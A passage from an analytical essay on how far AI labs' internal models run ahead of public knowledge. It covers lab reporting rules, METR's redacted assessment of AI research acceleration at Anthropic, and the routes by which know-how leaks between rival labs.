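Their reasons match the arguments above. Competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews as a reason to keep a model internal, limited computing power in 10, and security or the spread of capabilities in 6. Financial pressure came up in 10 interviews as a reason to release, and the possibility that a government would step in came up in 7. One lab researcher expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model to itself.

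These are informed opinions from a small group. The team invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of them found through personal connections and recommendations. People who accept an hour's interview about automated AI research probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline. The team used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories, so the count depends partly on how Claude classified ambiguous answers. Only 20 answers were clear, so moving one person to another category changes a result by five percentage points.

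The release of Fable 5 has since partly tested these answers, and the mixed ones were the most accurate. Anthropic sold the model to everyone but added a filter that switches to an Opus model when it detects work on frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The filter also hinders Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

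### The same delay can hide more progress

A delay in months becomes a gap in capability only when multiplied by the pace of progress:

capability lead = delay × pace

If the pace of progress doubles, a delay of 2.5 months between a lab's first use of a model and the public hearing of it covers as much progress as 5 months did before. METR has estimated roughly such a doubling at Anthropic. To keep the gap between insiders and the public from growing, a lab would have to cut its delay to about five weeks.

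The public waited seven months for GPT-4 and about three and a half months for a model as strong as Mythos. If progress in 2026 was twice as fast as in 2022, both waits covered about the same amount of progress, and the shorter wait in the table doesn't mean the public was any less far behind in capability.

The pace of research may also change during the delay, in which case each month's progress has to be counted separately. Suppose a lab keeps a model private for three months, and its research runs at the original speed in the first month, 1.5 times that speed in the second, and twice that speed in the third. At the end, its lead is 4.5 months of progress at the original speed. A lab could therefore move much further ahead of the public without deciding to be more secretive.

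The calculation works for capabilities but less well for Buck's 2.5 months as a whole, because faster progress on benchmarks doesn't mean there is twice as much to learn about a manager's character.

### What labs must tell governments

Three sets of rules require labs to report some information about models they use internally. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect at the start of 2027. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and Charnock and colleagues describe the rules' main requirements.

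| Rules | Regular reports covering internal use | Who receives them | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter | An office of New York's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
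| EU Code of Practice | A general safety framework, plus a detailed report on each model placed on the market, including its use in developing other models | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both state laws also require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. But the public gets a report on a particular model only when the developer makes that model available to a third party, so a lab could comply with either law while the public knew nothing about its best model.

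*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three gaps, the first of which is in scope. Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean many users, long use or heavy reliance on the results. In Europe, a lab that builds a model into a system for its own use may count as having placed the model on the market, which would trigger the detailed report, but nobody has tested this reading.

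Internal models also change continuously, which makes it hard to keep reports current. The paper gives the example of a model that a lab assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the lab judges each change to be minor, it need not report anything until the next quarterly summary. Regulators cannot independently verify these summaries, which come without the underlying test data. New York will at least require large developers to register, so the state will know who they are, though registration won't show which models they have.

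Anthropic published results for Mythos 42 days after internal use began, so a regulator relying on quarterly reports could have learned of the model from the news first. If progress is twice as fast, three months between reports covers as much of it as six months did before. Anthropic's voluntary reporting had a similar gap. The most capable model in its February 2026 risk report was Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos that month. The company's policy calls for such a report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

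Charnock and colleagues want labs to report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They also list what the reports should include, which the rules don't specify. One of their four top priorities is how far the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones in important fields. Reporting this regularly would measure the gap directly, so outsiders would no longer have to reconstruct it from scattered dates. They also suggest reporting what share of a lab's internal computing goes to unreleased models, which could reveal a shift towards secrecy early. They admit that publishing this share might push rivals to make the same shift, and they would let labs give sensitive details to regulators or evaluators in confidence.

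A lab could still understate what its models can do. Charnock and colleagues think labs have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. This is less reassuring for a model nobody outside the lab has used, since a false record would be exposed only if the truth came out some other way. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports alone are hard to verify, and point to METR's access to internal models at four labs as a way for outsiders to check them.

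## What did an evaluator with inside access see that the public could not?

METR later studied one of those four labs, Anthropic, in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, without much of the supporting evidence.

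### The access and its conditions

METR's evaluation of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of what it saw, including measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would score. Outsiders rarely see such forecasts; a system card covers a model that already exists.

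Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's staff neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's scores for what those models could do. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although it gave METR more than METR had expected. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

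Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). During the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Donations fund METR, and it took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

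Under the agreement, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended significantly on it.

### Twice as fast, with a wide margin

Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade.

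The published evidence centres on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates vary a good deal with the method.

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
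| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the main analysis makes the result look firmer than it is, because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One such assumption is how much harder the hardest questions are than the middling ones. The larger the assumed gap, the larger the measured advance when a model begins to solve the hardest questions. Brinsa reports that changing this kind of assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem is growing because Anthropic's models now solve most of the questions in its benchmarks.

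METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The starting period also matters, because if Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the company's pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. METR was quite uncertain about this share and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

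Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speedup in research came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff could see that research was going faster without knowing why, which limits what an outsider could learn by asking any one of them. They broadly described AI as a helper that could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

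### What unreleased models do to the trend

Anthropic's public models allow a less dramatic explanation, that the lab made a one-time jump rather than speeding up. Suppose a lab's score rises by 10 points a year until one exceptional model gains an extra 5 points at once. If later models improve at the old rate, the lab stays half a year ahead of its former trend. If they improve by 20 points a year, its lead over that trend keeps growing. We can tell which happened only from later models' scores.

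Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a jump worth about five months of progress. But Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above that trend. An outsider could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had built one exceptional model and was otherwise improving at its usual pace. Mowshowitz always doubted this but accepts that it was consistent with the public data.

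METR could add later models that the public had never used. It also knew when each became available to most employees, so it could put them on the same timeline as the released models. These extra models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. By Mowshowitz's account, they raised the estimate only modestly, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. They mattered more for ruling out an unchanged pace.

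The published chart could still reflect both a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew it this way in *dprkay's Shortform* and got a pace 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay suspects that METR is right about the present rate, but that progress for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times the old pace.

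The same chart shows that not every unreleased model is far better than the public ones. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. One of the two is called Model 2. Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased Model 2 in August and had no plans to ship it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If they are the same model, Anthropic held back a model that scored about the same as one customers could use.

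### One company and one index

A doubling at Anthropic doesn't establish a doubling across the industry, and Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up. Anthropic could be ahead of the others in automating research or have hired well at the right time. METR would need similar records from several labs to tell.

AECI is also a poor guide to how well models do work that is hard to grade. On 20 November METR published a separate evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

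Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. A model that writes experiments quickly but can't identify which ones are worth running could keep raising its AECI score while people still made the important decisions. But much of AI development consists of tasks with gradable results, so faster progress on those tasks is valuable to a lab even if it doesn't extend to other work.

### What Anthropic kept back

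METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR's report, which includes a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, shows roughly what Anthropic was willing to make public.

| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | An overall estimate and the trend in AECI | Key intermediate measures |
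| Causes | AI's estimated share, and the finding that training compute was not responsible | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and much of the evidence on AI's share |
| Future progress | No obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts |

Anthropic released the results but withheld most of the explanations. One cut falls in the middle of an employee's answer. The researcher gives a "favored interpretation" of the data, but the reader learns only that it is a factor other than AI.

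Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, which METR reported without endorsing, was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, agreed that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he considered the details commercially sensitive, Brinsa reports, and thought other labs could learn from them. This is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress if they reveal which change in training helped most, because a rival could copy it. A rival who learned only that Anthropic had doubled its pace would still have to find out how. It is less clear how a general description of bottlenecks would help a competitor, although knowing which problems Anthropic couldn't solve might save a rival some wasted effort.

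Buck ranked technical knowledge last because he was asking what would help him make AI safer. METR was asking how fast AI was improving, and some of the best evidence for that was technical.

Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one. The hidden evidence doesn't seem to have moved the estimate far in either direction, since METR's published overall figure of about 2 is close to the 1.9 from AECI alone. It may have made METR more confident that some acceleration was real, since METR treats 1.3 as a low figure while the alternative analyses go down to 1.1.

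Publishing all the evidence would probably not have produced a precise answer. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let other experts debate those interpretations. METR concedes that readers instead have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

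### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had already released publicly. The report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. The public version said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed this to investors as research not yet moving twice as fast.

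The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

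The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it would have been just as true if the estimate had been 1.3. A reader could not tell that the company's estimate was very close to the figure, or that the company thought it might already have passed it.

The exact number mattered because a factor of two is also the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

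In May, METR (2026) had also judged that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. In the August assessment, METR had much better data and disagreed more sharply about wording.

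The public waited twelve weeks, from 14 August to 5 November, to learn how close the private estimate had been to two. That is close to Buck's guess of a 2.5-month lead, though one case can't confirm an average. The information also came out in stages. According to Mowshowitz, writing on 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Readers of that system card would have been less surprised by METR's figure than people who had read only the August report.

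### The securities filing

In early November Anthropic addressed the same question in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains what the policy requires. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

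Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. She concluded from the public text and the policy that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

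Anthropic and Cotra agreed on the result, but she thought the evidence of acceleration up to October was enough, while the company relied partly on what it expected to happen next. I see two reasons to hesitate over her reading. METR compared recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy calls for the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, which may have been higher. And if only 80% of a doubling comes from AI, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate. Neither reason is decisive, since the policy requires only that the cause be plausible and METR's margin of error easily includes a larger effect.

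Anthropic publicly said "not yet" in August, then went from "may imminently" to "met" within about a week in November. The change was much smaller for readers of the private August report.

### What outsiders had expected

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who often writes about automated AI research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. These people follow the subject closely and know many lab employees, so their surprise is better evidence of an information gap than a newspaper reader's would be.

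Some earlier estimates measured something different from METR's, so they look closer to it than they were. In July Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good as before, allowed for coding being only part of research, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling each researcher's output doesn't make the company's models improve twice as fast.

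Cotra explains the difference with a simple model. Overall progress comes from training compute multiplied by algorithmic improvements, so in growth rates the two add up. Suppose each supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before. The algorithmic half then has to go three times as fast to double the total:

(1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2

If algorithms supply two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times is enough. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers' work must increase four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's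 staff reported in informal polls.

Her model also puts the earlier estimates on one scale. The comparison below uses the half-and-half split and leaves out the correction for easy ideas.

| Estimate | Increase in researchers' work | Resulting pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast, if it refers to overall progress | 1.7 to 2.6 times | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Kwa's lower limit | 2 times | 1.2 times |
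| METR's overall judgment | 9 times | 2 times |

By this calculation, Kwa's lower limit falls inside Greenblatt's range. The gap between Greenblatt's forecast and METR's finding also becomes much larger, because a pace of 2 instead of 1.3 implies that AI is multiplying researchers' work by nine instead of by less than three.

Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a much smaller effect very unlikely. The post took Anthropic's fourfold figure to mean that AI was as valuable as having technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In Cotra's simplified model, this would have raised the overall pace only 1.5-fold. Either AI's effect on staff grew enormously in a few months, or the post's doubts were misplaced, or the model is wrong and the pace can double with much less help. METR's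 published figures can't show which explanation is right, though its redacted evidence might.

Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She pointed out that if acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* team, who wrote a well-known scenario of rapid progress. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion but revised his views only slightly. He had made his larger revision earlier, because people inside the labs were already saying publicly that progress was speeding up.

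## How does information pass between rival labs?

Anthropic could cut anything from METR's report that it thought competitors might use. It has much less control over what employees remember when they leave, what they tell friends at other companies, and what suppliers notice while working for several labs. Competitors also study its products, and it occasionally exposes information by mistake.

A rival may learn a result, a recipe or a skill. A result is the fact that something works, for example that reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning makes a model much better at mathematics. Someone can repeat it accurately in a sentence without understanding it. A recipe is the method in enough detail to follow, such as which problems to train on and how to grade the answers, and passing it on takes a document or a long conversation between specialists. Skill is the ability to carry out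 the recipe, which includes noticing that a training run is going wrong and guessing the cause. It mostly reaches a rival when someone who has it changes labs.

### What a bare result is worth

Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas for improving its models, only one works, and each takes two months to test. If the lab tests them one at a time in random order, it needs 11 months on average to find the right one, compared with two months if it hears which idea worked for a rival.

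Even an unreliable rumour saves a lot of time. Suppose the lab hears a rumour that favours one idea and has an 80% chance of being right. The lab then needs two months if the rumour is right and an average of 12 if it is wrong, because it must still work through the other nine ideas. The overall average is four months. These numbers are invented, and a rich lab would test several ideas at once, so part of its saving would be in computing power instead of time. Knowing that a rival has succeeded also gives a lab a reason to try again after a failed first attempt, which is common.

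In a recent example, OpenAI produced a Navier–Stokes proof four days after hearing a rumour that other people had succeeded. The rumour wasn't the only cause, since OpenAI had also just seen its model improve sharply and might have tried the problems soon anyway.

### Leaks in older industries

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, measured leaks between companies using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. These periods presumably start from different events, so rivals didn't necessarily learn the details before they learned of the decision.

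In the one AI case with usable dates, the leak may also have taken a year or more, though that seems far too slow for a field where a lab may release several models in that time. Bob McGrew recalls that OpenAI worked on reasoning for years before it released o1 in September 2024. If "years" means at least two, the work had begun by September 2022, and the press first named Q* 14 months later, in November 2023. Rival labs may have heard about it much earlier than journalists did, so this is an upper limit on how long the work stayed secret from them.

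A company that knows about a rival's technology can still need years and substantial spending to copy it. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, asked companies in 130 lines of business how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. For a major new process without a patent, the typical answer was one to three years. In 112 of the 127 industries that answered the question about cost, the typical estimate was more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development. Respondents usually thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

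The same survey asked companies to rate ways of learning about a rival's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The last column below covers 43 industries that relied unusually heavily on personal contact to learn about new processes.

| Way of learning | New products, all industries | New processes, all industries | New processes, 43 industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
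| Taking the product apart | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Reading patents | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Across all industries, a firm's own research ranked first as a way to learn what a competitor had done, and conversation ranked last. One person who tried out the questionnaire explained that working out what a competitor has done can also help a firm's research on other things. In the 43 industries, hiring ranked first and conversation second. AI probably resembles those industries more than the average, because labs rarely license their training methods to each other and their researchers know one another well.

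These are executives' impressions from the 1980s, and an executive may not know where the engineers got an idea. The ranking of the routes seems more likely to hold for AI than the number of months, because an AI experiment may take days, while a new factory process took months.

A later paper, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations and found much longer lags. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. This is compatible with Mansfield's finding because he studied when rivals knew something, while a citation appears only after someone has built on the work and published the result. An AI lab that copies a rival's method may never publish anything, so a citation count would miss the copying.

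### Hiring and job interviews

A researcher who changes labs can bring results, recipes and skill together. Unlike a stolen document, she can answer follow-up questions and recognise in her new employer's failed experiment a mistake that her old team made a year ago. A researcher who takes documents with her also risks a lawsuit. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, similarly thinks that the findings of joint research between companies are best brought home in the minds of the employees who took part, but adds that American companies often lose those employees to other jobs.

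Much knowledge is still lost when a researcher changes labs. Labs compartmentalise their work, so a specialist in grading answers may know little about how her colleagues chose the problems. The methods she does know may depend on her old lab's chips, software and data. Her knowledge also goes out of date during any gap between jobs.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka predicts that no company will have technology that the others lack, mainly because researchers change jobs so often. He expects budgets and hardware to separate the companies instead. His prediction is plausible for ideas over a year or two, but less convincing over a few months. A lab can keep an advantage until someone who understands it leaves, and the people who know most about a new method may be the least inclined to leave while it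 is succeeding. OpenAI's reasoning method, for example, stayed secret from its rivals for longer than the company realised.

Smaller amounts of information pass through job interviews, even when the lab makes no offer. Candidates have to show that they did impressive work without explaining how they did it. Interviewers reveal something too, since a lab that asks every candidate about one obscure technique is probably working on it. Interviews therefore mostly reveal results and plans, within weeks of the work if the candidate still works at a rival lab. There is little public evidence on how much AI labs learn this way. Candidates also have a motive to exaggerate, so a lab may learn that a rival's project exists but overestimate how well it is going.

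### Why engineers talk to competitors

Von Hippel's study of steelmakers is the best evidence on why employees share secrets with rivals, and on when they stop. He studied American minimills, which melt scrap instead of making steel from ore. He chose the four largest of about 40 producers and six others at random, then asked their managers, mostly by telephone, whether they had know-how that competitors would want and whether they traded it. All ten firms traded know-how. Other firms had told him that Quanex behaved differently, so he added it as an eleventh and found that it did not trade.

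Engineers traded information through personal networks. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference, who might work for a direct competitor. That person would help if he judged that the answer wasn't vital to his own company and the caller seemed likely to be useful one day. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment, so skills could also pass between companies without anyone changing jobs.

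Managers knew about this and insisted on getting something in return. Chaparral, one of the largest firms, would not let competitors into its plant unless they let Chaparral into theirs. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the others and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal.

Von Hippel explains the behaviour with a simple model. R is what a piece of know-how is worth to a firm when its trading partner also has it, and ΔR is the extra it is worth when the partner doesn't. Two firms start with one piece each, and the two pieces are equally valuable.

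- If both share, each ends with 2R.
- If neither shares, each keeps R + ΔR.
- If only one shares, it ends with R and the other gets 2R + ΔR.

A firm always gains in the short run by taking information without giving any. But when firms deal with each other repeatedly, sharing gives each firm 2R and secrecy gives it R + ΔR, where R is the value of one firm's information and ΔR is the extra value of using it exclusively. Sharing is therefore better if R is greater than ΔR. If R is 10 and exclusive use adds 3, sharing gives each firm 20 and secrecy gives it 13. If exclusive use adds 15, sharing still gives 20 but secrecy gives 25, so the firms do better by keeping their information secret.

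Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when a large government contract was coming up, and started again after somebody had won it. The know-how was the same throughout, but before the contract was awarded, a rival had no time to work it out alone.

Applied to AI, the model predicts that engineers at rival labs will help each other with a bug in widely used training software but keep quiet about the method behind the next release. It also predicts that they will share less as the race gets tighter, which fits Buck's fear that gossip will stop when progress is fastest. Von Hippel suggested in his 1987 paper that such trading might occur wherever proprietary know-how gives a competitive advantage. But he found it absent or rare in some industries, including powdered metals, so AI labs may not behave like minimills.

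Another important difference is that the steel companies' managers approved of the trading, while AI labs would mostly punish it. An AI researcher who talks too freely is more likely serving his own interests than his employer's. He may want to get help later, impress people, or seem employable. Von Hippel notes that this last motive also limits how much people reveal, because nobody wants to hire a person with "a penchant for betrayal".

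Mansfield took the fast leakage in his figures to be a loss to innovators, but von Hippel asks whether much of it was trade. If the minimill firms were typical, firms that leaked know-how were often getting other firms' know-how in return. A lab that stopped all its employees from talking could then know less about its competitors without gaining much secrecy.

### Gossip between AI labs

The most direct testimony about AI comes from Buck, who hears some of his best gossip about one lab from friends at another. He says some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Such a rumour has usually passed through at least two people, one at each lab, and probably more, before it reaches him. People can pass on a result accurately this way, but almost certainly not a list of training settings.

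Von Hippel offers a reason why employees would pass on news about a third company. Recipients don't care who developed the know-how, but it is worth nothing to them if they already have it. A trader therefore does best by quickly passing on what he knows, including what he learned from others. This would make good gossip spread quickly among people who have something to trade, and slowly to everyone else.

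A commenter on Buck and Anders' post believes that much more information flows between the labs than from the labs to open-source developers. The commenter gives no examples, but this is the pattern one would expect from a trading network, whose members share with each other and exclude outsiders. Von Hippel suggests that American or Japanese chip makers might choose to trade information only within their own country. The makers of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, and probably few of their staff regularly attend parties in San Francisco.

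Buck doubts that labs have shared many secrets that the public didn't have. Several labs knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before the public did, but they may not have learned them through gossip. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have brought the knowledge with them, or each lab could have found the laws through its own experiments. OpenAI's mistake about its reasoning method is evidence against a very large flow of information, because a company whose staff heard everything would have known that its rivals didn't yet know the method. I suspect that the commenter is right about the comparison with open developers, but that the total flow is modest.

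### Aschenbrenner's warning in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known account of lax secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays on the race to build advanced AI. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with essentially no background checks or internal barriers, and that labs kept material on easily hacked commercial software. He said a spy only had to "go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He expected American labs to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and thought that protecting their algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

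Aschenbrenner's evidence was weaker than his claims. He cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023, which shows that an employee could take files from a company with relatively good security. He also noted that DeepMind placed itself at level 0, the lowest of five, on its own security scale. But that scale covered the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and not what researchers say at parties. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who believed that China was downloading all American AI research every night but called this his own assumption. Aschenbrenner described no particular secret that anyone had picked up at a party or through a window. He had worked at a lab and may well have seen this happen, but readers had only his word for it.

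The essay describes the labs as they were in mid-2024, and French-Owen's later account of layered permissions at OpenAI already seems to differ. Aschenbrenner's argument about who needs to know about a breakthrough has held up better. He thought that perhaps a few dozen people at a lab needed the implementation details, while many more had to know the basic idea. If so, a lab can protect the details without much trouble but will find it very hard to keep the basic idea secret.

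He compared labs with quantitative trading firms, where he said an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. He thought many AI secrets could be conveyed as quickly, and that the trading firms' success in keeping theirs showed that labs could do the same. Some AI secrets can be explained in an hour, such as the Chinchilla laws, which a competent team could apply the next day. But a lab whose method relies on thousands of carefully built training problems would keep its advantage even after many such conversations.

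### Suppliers, partners and investors

Minimill managers told von Hippel that they could hardly hide a change to their equipment, because suppliers who came to sell or repair machines would notice it and quickly tell the rest of the industry. AI labs also share suppliers. A company that sells chips or data-centre space to several labs knows how much each has ordered and when it wants delivery, possibly a year or more before the lab uses it to train a model. A contractor that writes training problems can see which skills a lab is paying to improve. But suppliers who gossip risk losing customers, and they mostly know about plans, since a huge chip order shows that a lab intends to do something big but not whether it will work.

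Partners can learn more about a lab's model by testing it themselves. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced its cybersecurity programme on 7 April, named Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia among the companies that would use Mythos Preview. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Google owns DeepMind, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so companies with a direct interest in rival labs could test the model while the public could only read about it. The access was for defensive security work, and there is no evidence that anyone passed what they learned to a rival lab's researchers. A partner's own tests would have given it an accurate picture of what the model could do, free of the distortions of rumour, but almost no information about how the model was built.

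Investors hear about revenue, spending and planned models when a lab is raising money, and some own shares in more than one lab. The information is recent but flattering, since the lab wants their money. An investor can probably repeat that a new model is coming in the autumn, but few could explain how it works, even if the lab had told them.

### Press leaks and the Mythos drafts

Journalists can reveal a secret to every rival on the same day. They mostly report results, plans and quarrels, because their sources want to talk about these and their readers can follow them. The 2023 reports about Q* included a good deal of speculation, but they gave competitors a name and a motive to look at reasoning. Aschenbrenner mentions articles that claimed to describe labs' technical advances in detail, so recipes may sometimes get out this way too. A rival's researchers can judge better than other readers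 which details make sense, but a source who has misunderstood his own company's work can still mislead them.

Labs sometimes leak information by accident. In 2026 Anthropic exposed draft material about Claude Mythos before it had announced the model. According to accounts of the drafts, the model belonged to a new tier called Capybara, which was larger and more intelligent than the Opus models, until then the company's best. Competitors could learn that Anthropic had a model it thought good enough for a new tier, and the model's larger size gave them a hint about how Anthropic had achieved this.

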